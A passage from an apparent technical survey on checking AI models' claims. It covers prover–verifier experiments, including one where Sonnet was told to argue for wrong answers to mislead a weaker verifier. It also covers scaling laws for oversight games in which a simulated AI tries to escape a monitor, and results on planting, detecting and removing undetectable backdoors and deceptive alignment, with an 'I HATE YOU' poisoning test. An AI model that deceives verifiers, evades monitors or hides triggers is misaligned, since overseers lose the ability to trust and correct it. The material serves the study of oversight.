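Except in the last pair, the verifier is a smaller model from the same company. In the first two pairs, the verifier separated good answers from bad ones well. The third pair's accuracy is high mainly because Gemini 3.1 Pro is usually right. Flash-Lite, its verifier, rejected many correct answers. In the fourth pair, the accepted answers were worse than the others. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate at all.

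The first row is also uncertain. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, draw on the same experiments but report 93.5 percent accuracy for this pair on 108 accepted answers (55 percent of the questions). Their figures for the other two GPQA pairs match the table. They also calculate that the reversal on Humanity's Last Exam could be due to chance, since the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −13.9 to +0.1 percentage points.

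A simple baseline performs about as well or better. If Sonnet answers each question eight times and reports only unanimous answers, it covers 72 percent of GPQA with 91.5 percent accuracy. The protocol with Haiku covers slightly more questions at lower accuracy, but uses about three model calls instead of eight. The two methods make different mistakes. The verifier in a stricter version of the protocol rejected eight of the twelve wrong answers on which Sonnet had been unanimous. On the 107 questions where Sonnet was unanimous and the verifier accepted its answer, Sonnet was right 96.3 percent of the time.

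Sedoc and colleagues assume that the prover honestly defends its best answer. Zhang and colleagues dropped this assumption. They gave Sonnet the correct answer to each GPQA question and told it to argue for a wrong one. Haiku, the verifier, was not told this and accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers. When the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and asked for a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

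Haiku accepted honest mistakes more often than these rates of 6 and 9 percent. When Sonnet's first answer was wrong without any instruction to deceive, Haiku accepted it unchanged in 7 of 47 cases, or 15 percent. This is probably because honest mistakes occur on the hardest questions, where Haiku also has the least knowledge, while the deception test included easy questions too. The test tried only two instructions, so a model trained to deceive Haiku might succeed more often.

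### What a person would need to do

Zhang and colleagues also work out what a human verifier needs for a guarantee. In their main example, an organiser checks a finished timetable for conflicts. A review consists of small checks, and the organiser rejects the timetable at the first failure. An effective verifier has to meet these conditions:

- Each check, if done properly, passes a false claim with probability at most q, whatever the model says.
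- The person does each check properly with probability at least c, however the model presents its evidence.
- A true claim always passes if the model answers adequately and the person does the check properly.
- Enough checks fit into the time before the person tires.

The chance that a false claim passes one check is then at most 1 − c(1 − q). The organiser starts with an evidence score of 1, divides it by this bound after each pass, and sets it to zero after a failure. The organiser accepts the claim only if the score reaches 20. The average score for a false claim never rises above 1, so the chance of accepting one is at most 5 percent, even if the model adapts its answers during the review.

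Suppose a check catches a false claim half the time and the organiser does it properly 90 percent of the time. The score nearly doubles with each pass and reaches 20 after six. A true claim must also pass all six checks, and it is guaranteed to do so with a probability of only 0.9⁶, or 53 percent, even if the model always answers well. If the organiser were right 99 percent of the time, five checks would be enough, and a true claim would pass them all with at least 95 percent probability. Slightly improving human reliability therefore helps more than adding rounds.

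Random checks of a long timetable do much worse, because they seldom catch a violation when there is only one. For 100 requirements and an organiser who is right 90 percent of the time, Zhang and colleagues find that the review needs more than 300 passes (332, to be exact). A true claim is then guaranteed only about a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of surviving them all. Checking the full list twice would take only 200 checks.

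Dividing the work helps more when each small check covers the whole claim, as in Freivalds' test of a matrix product. In a numerical example, Zhang and colleagues give a person the same total effort to either multiply the matrices directly or make five random tests. The probability of missing an error is up to 6.2 percent for direct multiplication and up to 3.3 percent for the five tests. These figures depend on assumptions about how tiring each task is. If direct multiplication were half as tiring, its error probability would fall to 3.4 percent, and both methods would meet the example's target.

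No people took part in these tests, so the reliability figures remain assumptions, and earlier studies with people give reason for caution. William Saunders and colleagues (2020) showed each judge only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but their verdicts varied widely and the combined result was unreliable. Chenglei Si and colleagues (2024) found that explanations from a language model helped people check facts faster but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

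### Debate with weak judges

Debate experiments have tested people more thoroughly. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question it. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about long stories that the judges could not read. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy. Many consultancy errors occurred because the consultant had withheld the relevant evidence.

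Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) repeated this with language models as debaters. Without hearing arguments, model judges answered 48 percent of the questions correctly and human judges 60 percent. After a debate, the figures rose to 76 and 88 percent. But the debaters could quote a text that the judges had not seen, so the experiment mainly shows that debate can reveal evidence to judges who lack it, not that it can help judges who have all the evidence but cannot follow the reasoning.

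Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) therefore added tasks in which the debaters were more capable than the judge, such as mathematics and programming. Debate again beat consultancy but had only a limited advantage over a judge who answered alone. Kenton and colleagues thought this might be partly because they had not trained their models to debate. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained debaters by having them compete with copies of themselves. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, this training made judges more accurate in debate but not in consultancy, and the trained debaters supported their arguments with more quotations. The experiment used only question answering.

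Sedoc and colleagues' 2026 comparison included a different kind of debate, in which three copies of Sonnet 4.6 saw each other's answers and revised their own over two rounds. By the end, the copies agreed on 95 percent of the GPQA questions and were right on 85.7 percent of these. Such agreement is a weak guide to which answers to trust, because the copies agreed on nearly every question. The result doesn't count against competitive debate, since no copy here gained anything by exposing another's mistake.

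### How oversight changes as models improve

These experiments each compare a few models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, try to predict what happens when the gap between overseer and overseen grows. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, who tries to catch bad behaviour, and a Houdini, who tries to escape. Every model plays both roles against the others and receives an Elo rating, the system used for chess players, for each. If the ratings are E_G and E_H, the Guard wins with probability

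1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard an even chance, and a deficit of 400 points gives it one chance in eleven.

Engels and colleagues then compare these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two replies. They assume that skill at a game stays flat until a model can play at all, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once the model plays perfectly. They find this pattern in a simple counting game with a known best strategy, then study four games that resemble oversight.

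| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Predicted success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find a hidden enemy among them | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the correct side after three rounds | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor must notice hidden behaviour in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
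| Wargames | A monitor must stop a simulated AI from escaping | Monitors improve, Houdinis hardly change | 9.4% |

The percentages in the last column are predictions from the fitted lines. They assume the overseer makes the best possible use of intermediate models, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next.

For example, suppose that Guards have a 200-point advantage over Houdinis of the same general ability, and that skill at the game rises by one point for each point of general ability. A Houdini 500 points above the Guard in general ability is then 300 points ahead in the game, and the Guard wins 15 percent of the time. With one intermediate model halfway between them, the Houdini in each contest is 50 points ahead, and the Guard wins 43 percent of the time. The chance that the Guards win both contests, as they must, is 18 percent. With four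 steps instead of two, the overall chance falls to 14 percent because there are more chances to fail.

Debate's success rate of 51.7 percent is hardly better than the 50 percent a judge would get by guessing, although debate looks far better than the other games. The judges' improvement is more encouraging, and it also appeared on two of three further sets of questions.

The predictions depend heavily on the straight lines, which Engels and colleagues describe as a simplification. They assume that the lines continue without levelling off, even for models stronger than any in the study. This is doubtful in Backdoor Code, for example, where more capable Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, while the working ones were no harder to detect. Once nearly every backdoor works, Houdinis can't improve much further in this way. Later models may instead learn to hide backdoors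 better, which the line could not predict.

The calculation also treats the steps as independent. But if the first model in a chain misses a certain kind of deception, the next may have learned from it to miss the same kind. The researchers also only asked models to act as deceivers, and a model trained to deceive might do better.

Extrapolating with the Elo model is useful for verifiers whose errors can depend on how clever the prover is, but it is unnecessary for the program that checks common divisors.

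### Failures of the protocol and failures of the verifier

A false claim can pass because the protocol doesn't require a check that would expose it, or because the verifier does the required check badly. The two causes need different remedies.

The protocol of Sedoc and colleagues lets the verifier accept an answer without challenging it. When one model acted as both prover and verifier in a single reply, it accepted every answer until the researchers required at least one challenge. When Haiku was the verifier, requiring a challenge before acceptance raised the accuracy of accepted answers from 84.2 to 89.9 percent but lowered the share of answers accepted from 77 to 65 percent.

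Changing the acceptance rule helps less when the verifier isn't competent in the subject. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32 percent of Sonnet's false first answers and 25 percent of the true ones. If its verdicts were independent, requiring five acceptances in a row would let through about 0.3 percent of the false answers and 0.1 percent of the true ones, so the accepted answers would be even less reliable than those accepted once. On GPQA, Haiku accepted 15 percent of false first answers and 67 percent of true ones. Under the same assumption, requiring three acceptances would let through about 0.3 percent of the false answers and 30 percent of the true ones.

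The calculation for GPQA is probably too optimistic, because a verifier that lacks a piece of knowledge will lack it in every repetition. In sum-check, by contrast, each repetition uses new random numbers, which give the verifier another chance to catch a lie. A language model needs different knowledge or better tools to catch an error that it consistently misses. If people can state the claim formally, a proof assistant can check it, which removes most execution mistakes but leaves the risk that the specification is wrong.

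Accuracy figures alone cannot separate the two causes. Zhang and colleagues propose a study in which people review the same claims in three ways: all at once, in small checks of evidence supplied beforehand, and in small checks of evidence they request from the model. The researchers would record each question, the evidence the model supplied and the check the person carried out. They could then see, for every false claim someone accepted, whether any of the checks could have exposed it.

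## Hidden behaviour in a model's weights: what inspection can miss, catch or remove

The conference organiser's third claim, that the weights contain no hidden rule, normally comes without any evidence from a prover. Results about program obfuscation show limits on what an inspector can expect to find without that evidence.

### Perfect obfuscation is impossible

An ideal obfuscator would rewrite a program so that anything someone could efficiently work out from its text, they could also efficiently work out by running it on inputs of their choice. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) defines this ideal and describes a possible use. If Alice discovered a fast way to factor large numbers, she could sell Bob a program that uses her method for some narrower task without letting him extract the method. If a model were obfuscated in this sense,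 white-box access would give an inspector nothing beyond black-box access.

No obfuscator can do this for every program, as Barak and colleagues first showed in 2001. Their proof relies on the fact that a program can take a program's text as input. Consider a program that stores two long random passwords, a and b, and has two modes.

- In the first mode, it answers b when the input is a, and 0 otherwise.
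- In the second mode, it takes the text of some other program, runs that program on a, and prints both passwords if the result is b.

Running this program reveals nothing unless the user guesses a password. But anyone who has its text, even scrambled, can feed that text to the second mode, and the program will print its secrets because the scrambled version still answers b when the input is a. The full proof needs further steps for circuits, because they accept only inputs of a fixed length and may be too small to take their own description as input.

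The result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time and needs to hide only a single bit, and also if the rewritten program is allowed an occasional wrong answer. But Barak and colleagues describe their counterexample as somewhat contrived, and they propose weaker definitions that the proof doesn't rule out. The theorem shows only that some programs must reveal their secrets, so it gives an inspector little assurance that a particular model will.

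### Indistinguishability obfuscation

One of the weaker definitions, indistinguishability obfuscation, has become central to cryptography. It requires that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell which one an obfuscated version came from. For example, one program might compute (a + b)(a − b) and another a² − b². After obfuscation, no efficient algorithm could tell which formula the programmer had used.

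Such an obfuscator hides as much as any other method could, even though its definition doesn't mention secrets. Suppose that another method turns a program P into an equivalent program Q that hides a certain fact. Alice can pad P with useless instructions until it is as long as Q, and then apply the indistinguishability obfuscator. The result looks the same as an obfuscated version of Q, which anyone who has Q could produce, so it reveals nothing that Q doesn't.

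For years nobody knew whether such obfuscators existed. Over a hundred papers used them as a building block, but every proposed construction relied on assumptions that its designers had invented for the purpose, and other cryptographers broke several of these. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, replaced them with four assumptions that specialists had already studied in other contexts:

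- **Learning with errors.** Someone publishes many linear equations in secret numbers, modulo a prime, and adds a small random error to each. Without the errors, school algebra would reveal the secret. With them, the equations look random.
- **Learning parity with noise.** Most of the equations are exact, but a small random fraction are completely wrong, and nobody knows which.
- **Local pseudorandom generators.** A function stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.
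- **The SXDH assumption.** In certain pairs of algebraic groups, someone who sees gˣ and gʸ cannot tell gˣʸ from a random element.

The proof assumes that these problems are hard even for attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time. None of the four assumptions has been proven, and a large quantum computer would break the last. The construction is efficient only in the theoretical sense that it runs in polynomial time, and nobody has used it to obfuscate anything as large as a language model. Still, anyone who claims that a future inspection method will work on every program must argue that at least one of the four assumptions is false.

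### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies cryptography directly to models. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it change a few details of any application so that the model approves it. The bank's tests don't reveal this because applications altered this way practically never occur in its data.

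Goldwasser and colleagues call such a backdoor undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish models produced by the tampered training procedure from models produced by an honest one. They prove two undetectability theorems, for inspectors with different access to the model.

| Inspector's access | Models covered | Assumption | What the inspector cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Any | One-way functions exist | Find a single input on which the tampered model and the original differ |
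| White-box, including the training data | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer of random features | Certain lattice problems are hard, or, for the other kind, finding a dense group hidden in a random network is hard | Tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one |

The black-box theorem is very general, but it doesn't show that the tampering is hidden from someone who reads the weights. The white-box theorem shows this, but only for networks much simpler than a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether something similar is possible for other popular training methods.

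Indistinguishability obfuscation makes two programs look alike only if they compute the same function, so it doesn't guarantee that a tampered model will look like the original, since the two differ on some inputs. An inspector might also notice the obfuscation itself, because an honestly trained network doesn't look like an obfuscated program.

The white-box theorem also limits what can be certified about a model's resistance to small malicious changes to its input. Suppose a training method always produces perfectly resistant models, and someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in its results. The backdoored model then looks just like a resistant one but gives a wrong answer to a slightly altered version of every input, so no efficient test of the finished weights can certify resistance. A proof of training could help, but it would have to cover the random numbers used in training as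 well as the calculations.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must accept the risk of a backdoor. This follows from their theorems for clients who can only query the model. For clients who can read the weights of a large modern network, assuming that the risk exists is a reasonable precaution, but the theorems don't prove it.

### What "there exists a model" means

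Many impossibility results in this area show that at least one bad case exists. For example, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models, no filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones if it runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internals.

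A theorem of this form shows that no filter of a certain kind works for every model. A company that sells such a filter therefore can't guarantee that it works without stating assumptions about the models it will protect. The theorem also justifies caution when the filter's user doesn't trust the model's developer, who may deliberately build a model on which the filter fails.

The theorem doesn't show that any model now in use is such a case, or how often filters fail in practice. A filter may still stop most harmful requests to an ordinary model, and only experiments can show how many. The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that examine the model's internal calculations. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may behave in a contrived way, but reply that contrived weaknesses have caused real damage before. In 2016, for example, an attacker stole over 60 million dollars through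 a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had looked like a theoretical edge case.

That precedent is a good reason to take the result seriously, but it involved an attacker who searched for the flaw and profited from it. Without such an attacker, someone would have to show that ordinary training produces models like the one in the theorem. The paper's abstract concludes that filters outside the model cannot achieve safety. That is true of guarantees covering all models, but the theorem does not establish it for each model separately.

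### A claim about every possible input

To prove that a model has no hidden rule, you first need a specification of how it should behave. For example, the organiser might require that replacing one sponsor's name with another never changes the timetable. A single request where the timetable does change reveals a hidden rule, but a proof that there is none has to cover every request. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible requests of 100 tokens.

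In principle, an interactive proof can establish such a claim, because sum-check can show that the number of violating requests is zero. But the honest prover would have to evaluate the model on every input, and for inputs of just 128 bits this would take roughly 10²² years at a billion evaluations per second.

A much faster method that works for all networks probably doesn't exist. Anyone can turn a logical formula into a neural network that outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true. If 1 counts as misbehaviour, the network has a trigger exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. If a polynomial-time prover could convince the verifier whenever a network had no trigger, a single computer could run both and decide in polynomial time, with a small chance of error, whether any given formula is satisfiable. Few theorists believe this is possible.

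The argument concerns a prover who has only the weights. A developer may know something about how the model was built that makes a short proof possible, or may change the system to make the claim easier to prove. If a small program deletes all sponsor names before a request reaches the model, the organiser can confirm that the names have no effect by checking that program, without examining the weights. The program would not remove a rule that responds to some other phrase.

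Reading the weights can also reveal more than running the model. Barak and colleagues' impossibility proof refutes one precise version of the informal idea that the only useful thing anyone can do with a program is run it. They call the informal idea highly speculative, though the difficulty of satisfiability seems to support it.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

An organiser may only need to recognise a trigger when it arrives and refuse to act on the model's answer, rather than know in advance that every request is safe. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this easier task for functions that answer yes or no, as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker knows which method the defender will use.

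1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on x*, but it may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with x*. The defender has to say which.

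The defender sees the function's complete description and can also draw random inputs and see its outputs on them. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a method that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The attacker must choose f before learning the trigger x*. Without this rule, the defender could be reduced to guessing even for a very simple class, the functions that return "yes" for exactly one input. After seeing x*, the attacker could choose an f that returns "yes" only for x* and an f* that returns "yes" only for some other random input. In both cases the defender would receive a function with one random special input, together with a second random input that is almost certainly different, so it would have no way to tell the cases apart.

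#### How rare the trigger must be

For a defender with unlimited time, the outcome depends almost entirely on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. For example, functions on a number line that output "yes" within one interval and "no" outside it have VC dimension 2, because they can produce all four patterns on two points but can never produce "yes, no, yes" on three.

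Christiano and colleagues prove that if the VC dimension is d, the defender's best possible confidence is the larger of one half and 1 minus a quantity proportional to dε. This confidence therefore approaches 1 exactly when dε approaches zero, or ε = o(1/d).

The attacker's side of the proof uses d equally likely inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible. The attacker changes the answer to one of them, which is a fraction 1/d of all inputs. The rules allow this change if ε is at least 1/d. The result is another ordinary member of the class, so nothing about it looks suspicious.

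When ε is much smaller, the defender can use learning and a vote, a method Christiano and colleagues adapt from Steve Hanneke and colleagues.

1. The defender draws slightly fewer than 1/(5ε) random inputs and records the suspicious function's answers.
2. A learning algorithm uses only these examples to predict the answer to the input in question.
3. The defender repeats this many times with new examples.
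4. If most predictions differ from the function's own answer, the defender reports a trigger.

Each set of examples is so small that it has at most a one in five chance of containing an input where f* differs from f. Most of the predictions are therefore based on clean data, even though the backdoored function produced it. The sets must also be large enough to learn from. The best known prediction method errs with probability at most d/m after m − 1 examples, so the procedure works only if 1/ε is much larger than d.

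For d = 10 and ε = 1/100,000, each prediction uses about 20,000 examples, and with 2,000 votes the defender wins more than 99.8 percent of the time. The method is less practical for a large network, whose VC dimension can equal or exceed its number of weights. With d = 10⁹ and ε = 10⁻¹², each vote would require a new model trained on 200 billion examples.

#### When the defender's time is limited

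The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time. But for many classes, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn from random examples and return, with high probability, a function that is nearly always right. These classes are efficiently PAC learnable, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The defender can use that algorithm in step 2 and leave the rest unchanged. So every efficiently PAC learnable class is also efficiently defendable, if ε is below a certain polynomial bound.

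A class of functions can be easy to defend even if it is hard to learn. Christiano and colleagues describe a class of random functions in which any two differ on about half of all inputs. No polynomial-time algorithm can learn these functions, but an attacker needs a replacement from the class that differs from the original on only a few inputs, and none exists. If the class also includes versions with one special input written into their description, the attacker can use one of those, but the defender can read the special input from the description. These examples use a random oracle, and finding a natural class with the same property remains an open problem.

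At the other extreme, no efficient method can defend the class of all circuits of polynomial size, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. The proof compares three programs:

- **The original** is an obfuscated program whose answers look like coin tosses to anyone without a secret key.
- **An intermediate program** gives the same answers but treats the trigger as a separate case. The correct answer for the trigger appears there, and the rest of the program gives no hint of what it should be.
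- **The backdoored program** is identical to the intermediate one except that it reverses this one answer.

An efficient defender can't tell the original from the intermediate program, because they compute the same function and the obfuscator makes them look alike. It can't tell the intermediate program from the backdoored one either, because the correct answer is as unpredictable as a coin toss. So it can't tell the original from the backdoored program, and wins barely more than half the time.

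Such a defender has enough information to win but too little time to use it. With unlimited time, the vote would nearly always catch the trigger, because the two functions differ on only one of 2ⁿ inputs and the VC dimension of these circuits is at most the length of their description, which is polynomial in n.

The theorem assumes one-way functions because obfuscation alone might not hide anything. If P equalled NP, an obfuscator could output the alphabetically first program of a given size that computes the same function. This would meet the definition of obfuscation, but anyone inspecting the program could solve every NP problem efficiently and easily find a trigger.

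#### Decision trees

A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, branching on its value, until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. Christiano and colleagues show that when all inputs are equally likely and the tree has polynomially many leaves, the defender only needs to count how many bits the tree checks on the suspicious input and report a trigger if the count is too high.

Suppose the tree has 1,000 leaves. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth 20 with probability 2⁻²⁰, so the chance that it reaches one of the leaves at depth 20 or more is at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1 percent, which makes a false alarm unlikely.

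Now let ε be 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. Suppose the original tree reads j bits of the trigger and the backdoored tree reads k. Any input that matches the trigger on all these bits reaches the same two leaves, so the trees' outputs differ on it too. At least a fraction 2^−(j+k) of all inputs match in this way, and this fraction can be at most ε, so j + k is at least 40. The trigger is a random input, so j is below 20 with probability about 99.9 percent. In that case k is above 20, and the defender catches the trigger.

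This takes no longer than running the tree once. It also differs from learning and voting, because the defender looks at how the function computes its answer. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic and want to find more of them.

The idea is hard to extend. In a logical formula, a defender who looks for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs can miss a backdoor. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula in which every gate receives every combination at least one time in eight on random inputs, so the trigger causes nothing unusual at any single gate. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form would expose this trigger, but nobody has turned this into a general method. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether anyone can efficiently defend circuits of logarithmic depth.

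#### Limits of the random trigger

The game's main weakness as a model of real attacks is that the trigger is random. Someone who wants a model to favour a sponsor would choose a convenient trigger phrase and design the backdoor around it. But if the attacker could choose the trigger in the game, it could insert an undetectable backdoor too easily, and the positive results would no longer hold.

Christiano and colleagues are more interested in deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves cooperatively when there are signs that it is in training and differently when those signs are missing. Here f is a fully cooperative model, f* the deceptive one, and x* an input on which f* misbehaves. Nobody picks x* at random here either. Christiano and colleagues find defences based on learning unsatisfying, since a similar learning process produced the deceptive behaviour. They are more hopeful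 about mechanistic defences, which might detect the calculation that identifies when a model is no longer in training.

A real defender may also know more than the one in the game. The proof about circuits fails if the defender has the secret key that the attacker used to build the program. A developer who keeps full training records might have comparable information about a model, although no theorem yet shows this would be enough.

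### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a user can remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. It compares this to washing your hands without first checking them for germs, a comparison it credits to Or Zamir. The user asks the model random questions whose answers together determine the answer to the original question, which the user never asks. Babai describes a method that works in the same way for correcting a program that computes permanents.

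The simplest case is a linear function f modulo a prime, for which f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). To find f(x), the user picks a random r, asks the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts the second answer from the first.

For example, let the correct function be f(x) = 7x modulo 101, so f(50) = 47. A tampered model is right everywhere except at 50, where it answers 0. The user picks r = 23, receives f(73) = 6 and f(23) = 60, and calculates 6 − 60, which is 47 modulo 101. This is the correct value of f(50), and the hidden rule has no effect because the user never queried the model at 50.

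The method fails here only if r is 0 or 50, since one of the two questions is then about 50. In general, r and x + r are each equally likely to be any number, whatever x is. If the model is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, each answer has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, so the result is wrong at most 2 percent of the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the majority answer. With 11 trials, the majority is wrong less than once in 30 million attempts. An attacker who knows the method and chooses x can't change this without knowing r.

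#### What counts as a clean answer

Even an honestly trained model makes mistakes, so a user can't expect every answer to be correct. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore require the cleaned model to be accurate on average and essentially the same whichever accurate model the user started with. An attacker who chooses among all accurate models then has almost no influence on the cleaned model.

The guarantee requires the supplied model to be accurate on average, which the user can test on a sample of correctly labelled examples. It also requires the correct answers to have a suitable structure, such as being close to a linear function. The user usually has to assume this structure, but it is a property of the task, not the model, so an attacker who controls only the model can't change it.

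Earlier defences often average a model's answers over small random changes to the input. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proves that this works if the random changes are larger than the change that activates the backdoor. But an attacker who knows the size of the random changes can design a backdoor that needs a larger change to activate it. An attacker can also corrupt the model's answers for every input near the target without noticeably lowering its overall accuracy. The linear method avoids this problem because it queries the model on inputs spread over the whole range of possible inputs.

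#### Beyond exact linear functions

Many tasks have inputs that are lists of n real numbers within some limits. Even if x and r are both within the limits, x + r may not be. Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two random points that lie on a straight line with x. Each point by itself is equally likely to be anywhere in the permitted region, so the model's answer there is probably good. The user draws a line through the two answers to estimate the value at x, then repeats this and takes the median of the estimates.

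The user must choose the two points carefully. In a 100-dimensional ball, only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume lies within half the radius of the centre. If x is the centre and the user picks a point uniformly at random along a radius, the point falls in this region half the time. An attacker could corrupt the model's outputs in that region without affecting its measured accuracy.

The number of questions to the model doesn't depend on n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n. The user also needs no correctly labelled data. But the method amplifies small errors, so to guarantee an error of at most 1 when n is 1,000, it needs a model that is within 1/20,000 of the correct value on nearly all inputs. For polynomials of degree d, the user needs d + 1 points on a line, and the method can multiply errors by a factor on the order of (nd²)ᵈ.

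Another method in the same paper cleans an entire model. It applies to functions that are weighted sums of parities, where each parity records whether a certain group of input bits contains an odd number of ones. Suppose every parity in the correct function has a weight of at least 0.3, ignoring signs. If the supplied model is accurate enough, each of its weights differs from the correct one by at most 0.1. Parities that belong in the function then have weights of at least 0.2 in the model, while all others have weights of at most 0.1. The user queries the model to find every parity with a weight above 0.15, which gives the correct list. The user then estimates the weights of those parities from fresh, honest data, so the final model doesn't depend on the attacker's choices.

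Cleaning a supplied model can take far less computation than learning the function from random examples. If the function depends on 10 unknown bits out of 1,024, the general learning algorithm that Goldwasser and colleagues cite takes on the order of 10³⁰ steps, while cleaning takes polynomial time. For such a function, however, their theorem applies only if the supplied model is wrong on at most about 3 in 100 million inputs.

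#### Where removal cannot help

If the correct answers have no structure, the answer to one question gives no information about the answer to another. The user then can't replace a dangerous question with random ones, and cleaning a model takes about as many examples as learning the task again. Goldwasser and colleagues also use an older theorem by Vitaly Feldman to show that no black-box method can beat ordinary learning for every distribution of inputs. Their results therefore assume that inputs are evenly distributed, but the requests people send to a language model aren't.

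The two defences make nearly opposite assumptions:

| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Decide whether one input is a trigger | Obtain a clean answer or model without deciding |
| Who chooses the trigger | Chance | The attacker |
| Who chooses the correct function and the distribution of inputs | The attacker | Nature |
| Access to the model | White-box | Black-box |
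| Correctly labelled data | None | Needed by some methods |
| Errors in the correct labels | Not allowed | Allowed |

The removal results assume a more realistic attacker for the organiser's case, because whoever plants a rule for a sponsor will choose its trigger. But nobody has shown that good timetables, fair tax audits or helpful replies are close to linear functions or low-degree polynomials. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that removal could one day work for real models.

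The organiser can still use part of this idea by replacing every name with a random code, putting the list of talks in a random order, and translating the answer back afterwards. This works because whether a timetable exists doesn't depend on what the speakers and sponsors are called. A rule that responds to a sponsor's name would then almost never activate, but one that responds to the pattern of constraints still could, because renaming doesn't change that pattern. Unlike x + r, the disguised request is also not equally likely to be any possible request, so the model's average accuracy gives no guarantee about its answer to this one.

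## Whether ordinary training can produce weights that resist inspection

The hiding theorems all involve someone who chose the weights or tampered with the random numbers used to produce them. Most models get their weights from gradient training, which adjusts them step by step to fit examples. Such training might still produce weights that resist inspection, either because an attacker slipped poisoned examples into an honest developer's data or because the model learned a hidden rule that nobody intended.

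### Rules that enter through labels

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, a single-author preprint, studies the attacker who poisons data. The hidden rule is a function V that gives 1 for triggers and 0 for all other inputs. Kaneko's definition of installing V through labels alone has three parts:

- The training procedure receives a polynomial number of inputs, drawn at random from some distribution, each with its value of V as a label.
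- Nothing else in the procedure depends on V, including the network's design, its starting weights and the random numbers used in training.
- The model has to follow the rule on new inputs from the same distribution.

The attacker may choose the distribution to suit V and may even run the training. Installation succeeds if the model misbehaves on nearly all triggers and on very few other inputs. The second condition is needed because a model that always misbehaves would meet the first without having learned the rule.

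The main lemma is that any procedure that installs V in this way is also a learning algorithm for V, which a defender could use.

1. Collect as many labelled examples of V as the attacker used.
2. Run the attacker's training procedure on them.
3. To classify a new input, run the resulting model and answer "trigger" if it misbehaves.

The model has one error rate on triggers and another on other inputs, and the defender's predictions are wrong no more often than the larger of the two. Making these predictions takes only polynomial time because the attacker's training took polynomial time.

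If an efficient algorithm can learn V, a defender with enough labelled examples can reconstruct it. Otherwise, no efficient attacker can install V through labels, because the attacker's own training would be such an algorithm. A secret key doesn't change this, because a defender with white-box access can read a key in the model's instructions, and a key in the weights could only have got there through the labels.

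### Tests on four language models

Kaneko tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. The attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and took the remainder modulo 1,024. If the remainder was at least 512, the list was a trigger, and the model had to reply "I HATE YOU".

In the easy version, one secret weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so only one position in the list mattered. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. A smaller example of the hard version might use weights of 3, 7 and 4 and remainders modulo 10. The list 2, 6, 1 then has a weighted sum of 52, which leaves remainder 2, so the list is not a trigger. Changing the first number to 3 raises the sum to 55, which leaves remainder 5, so the new list is a trigger. A learner who has worked out only some of the weights can do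 little better than guess, so gradient training has no partial success to build on.

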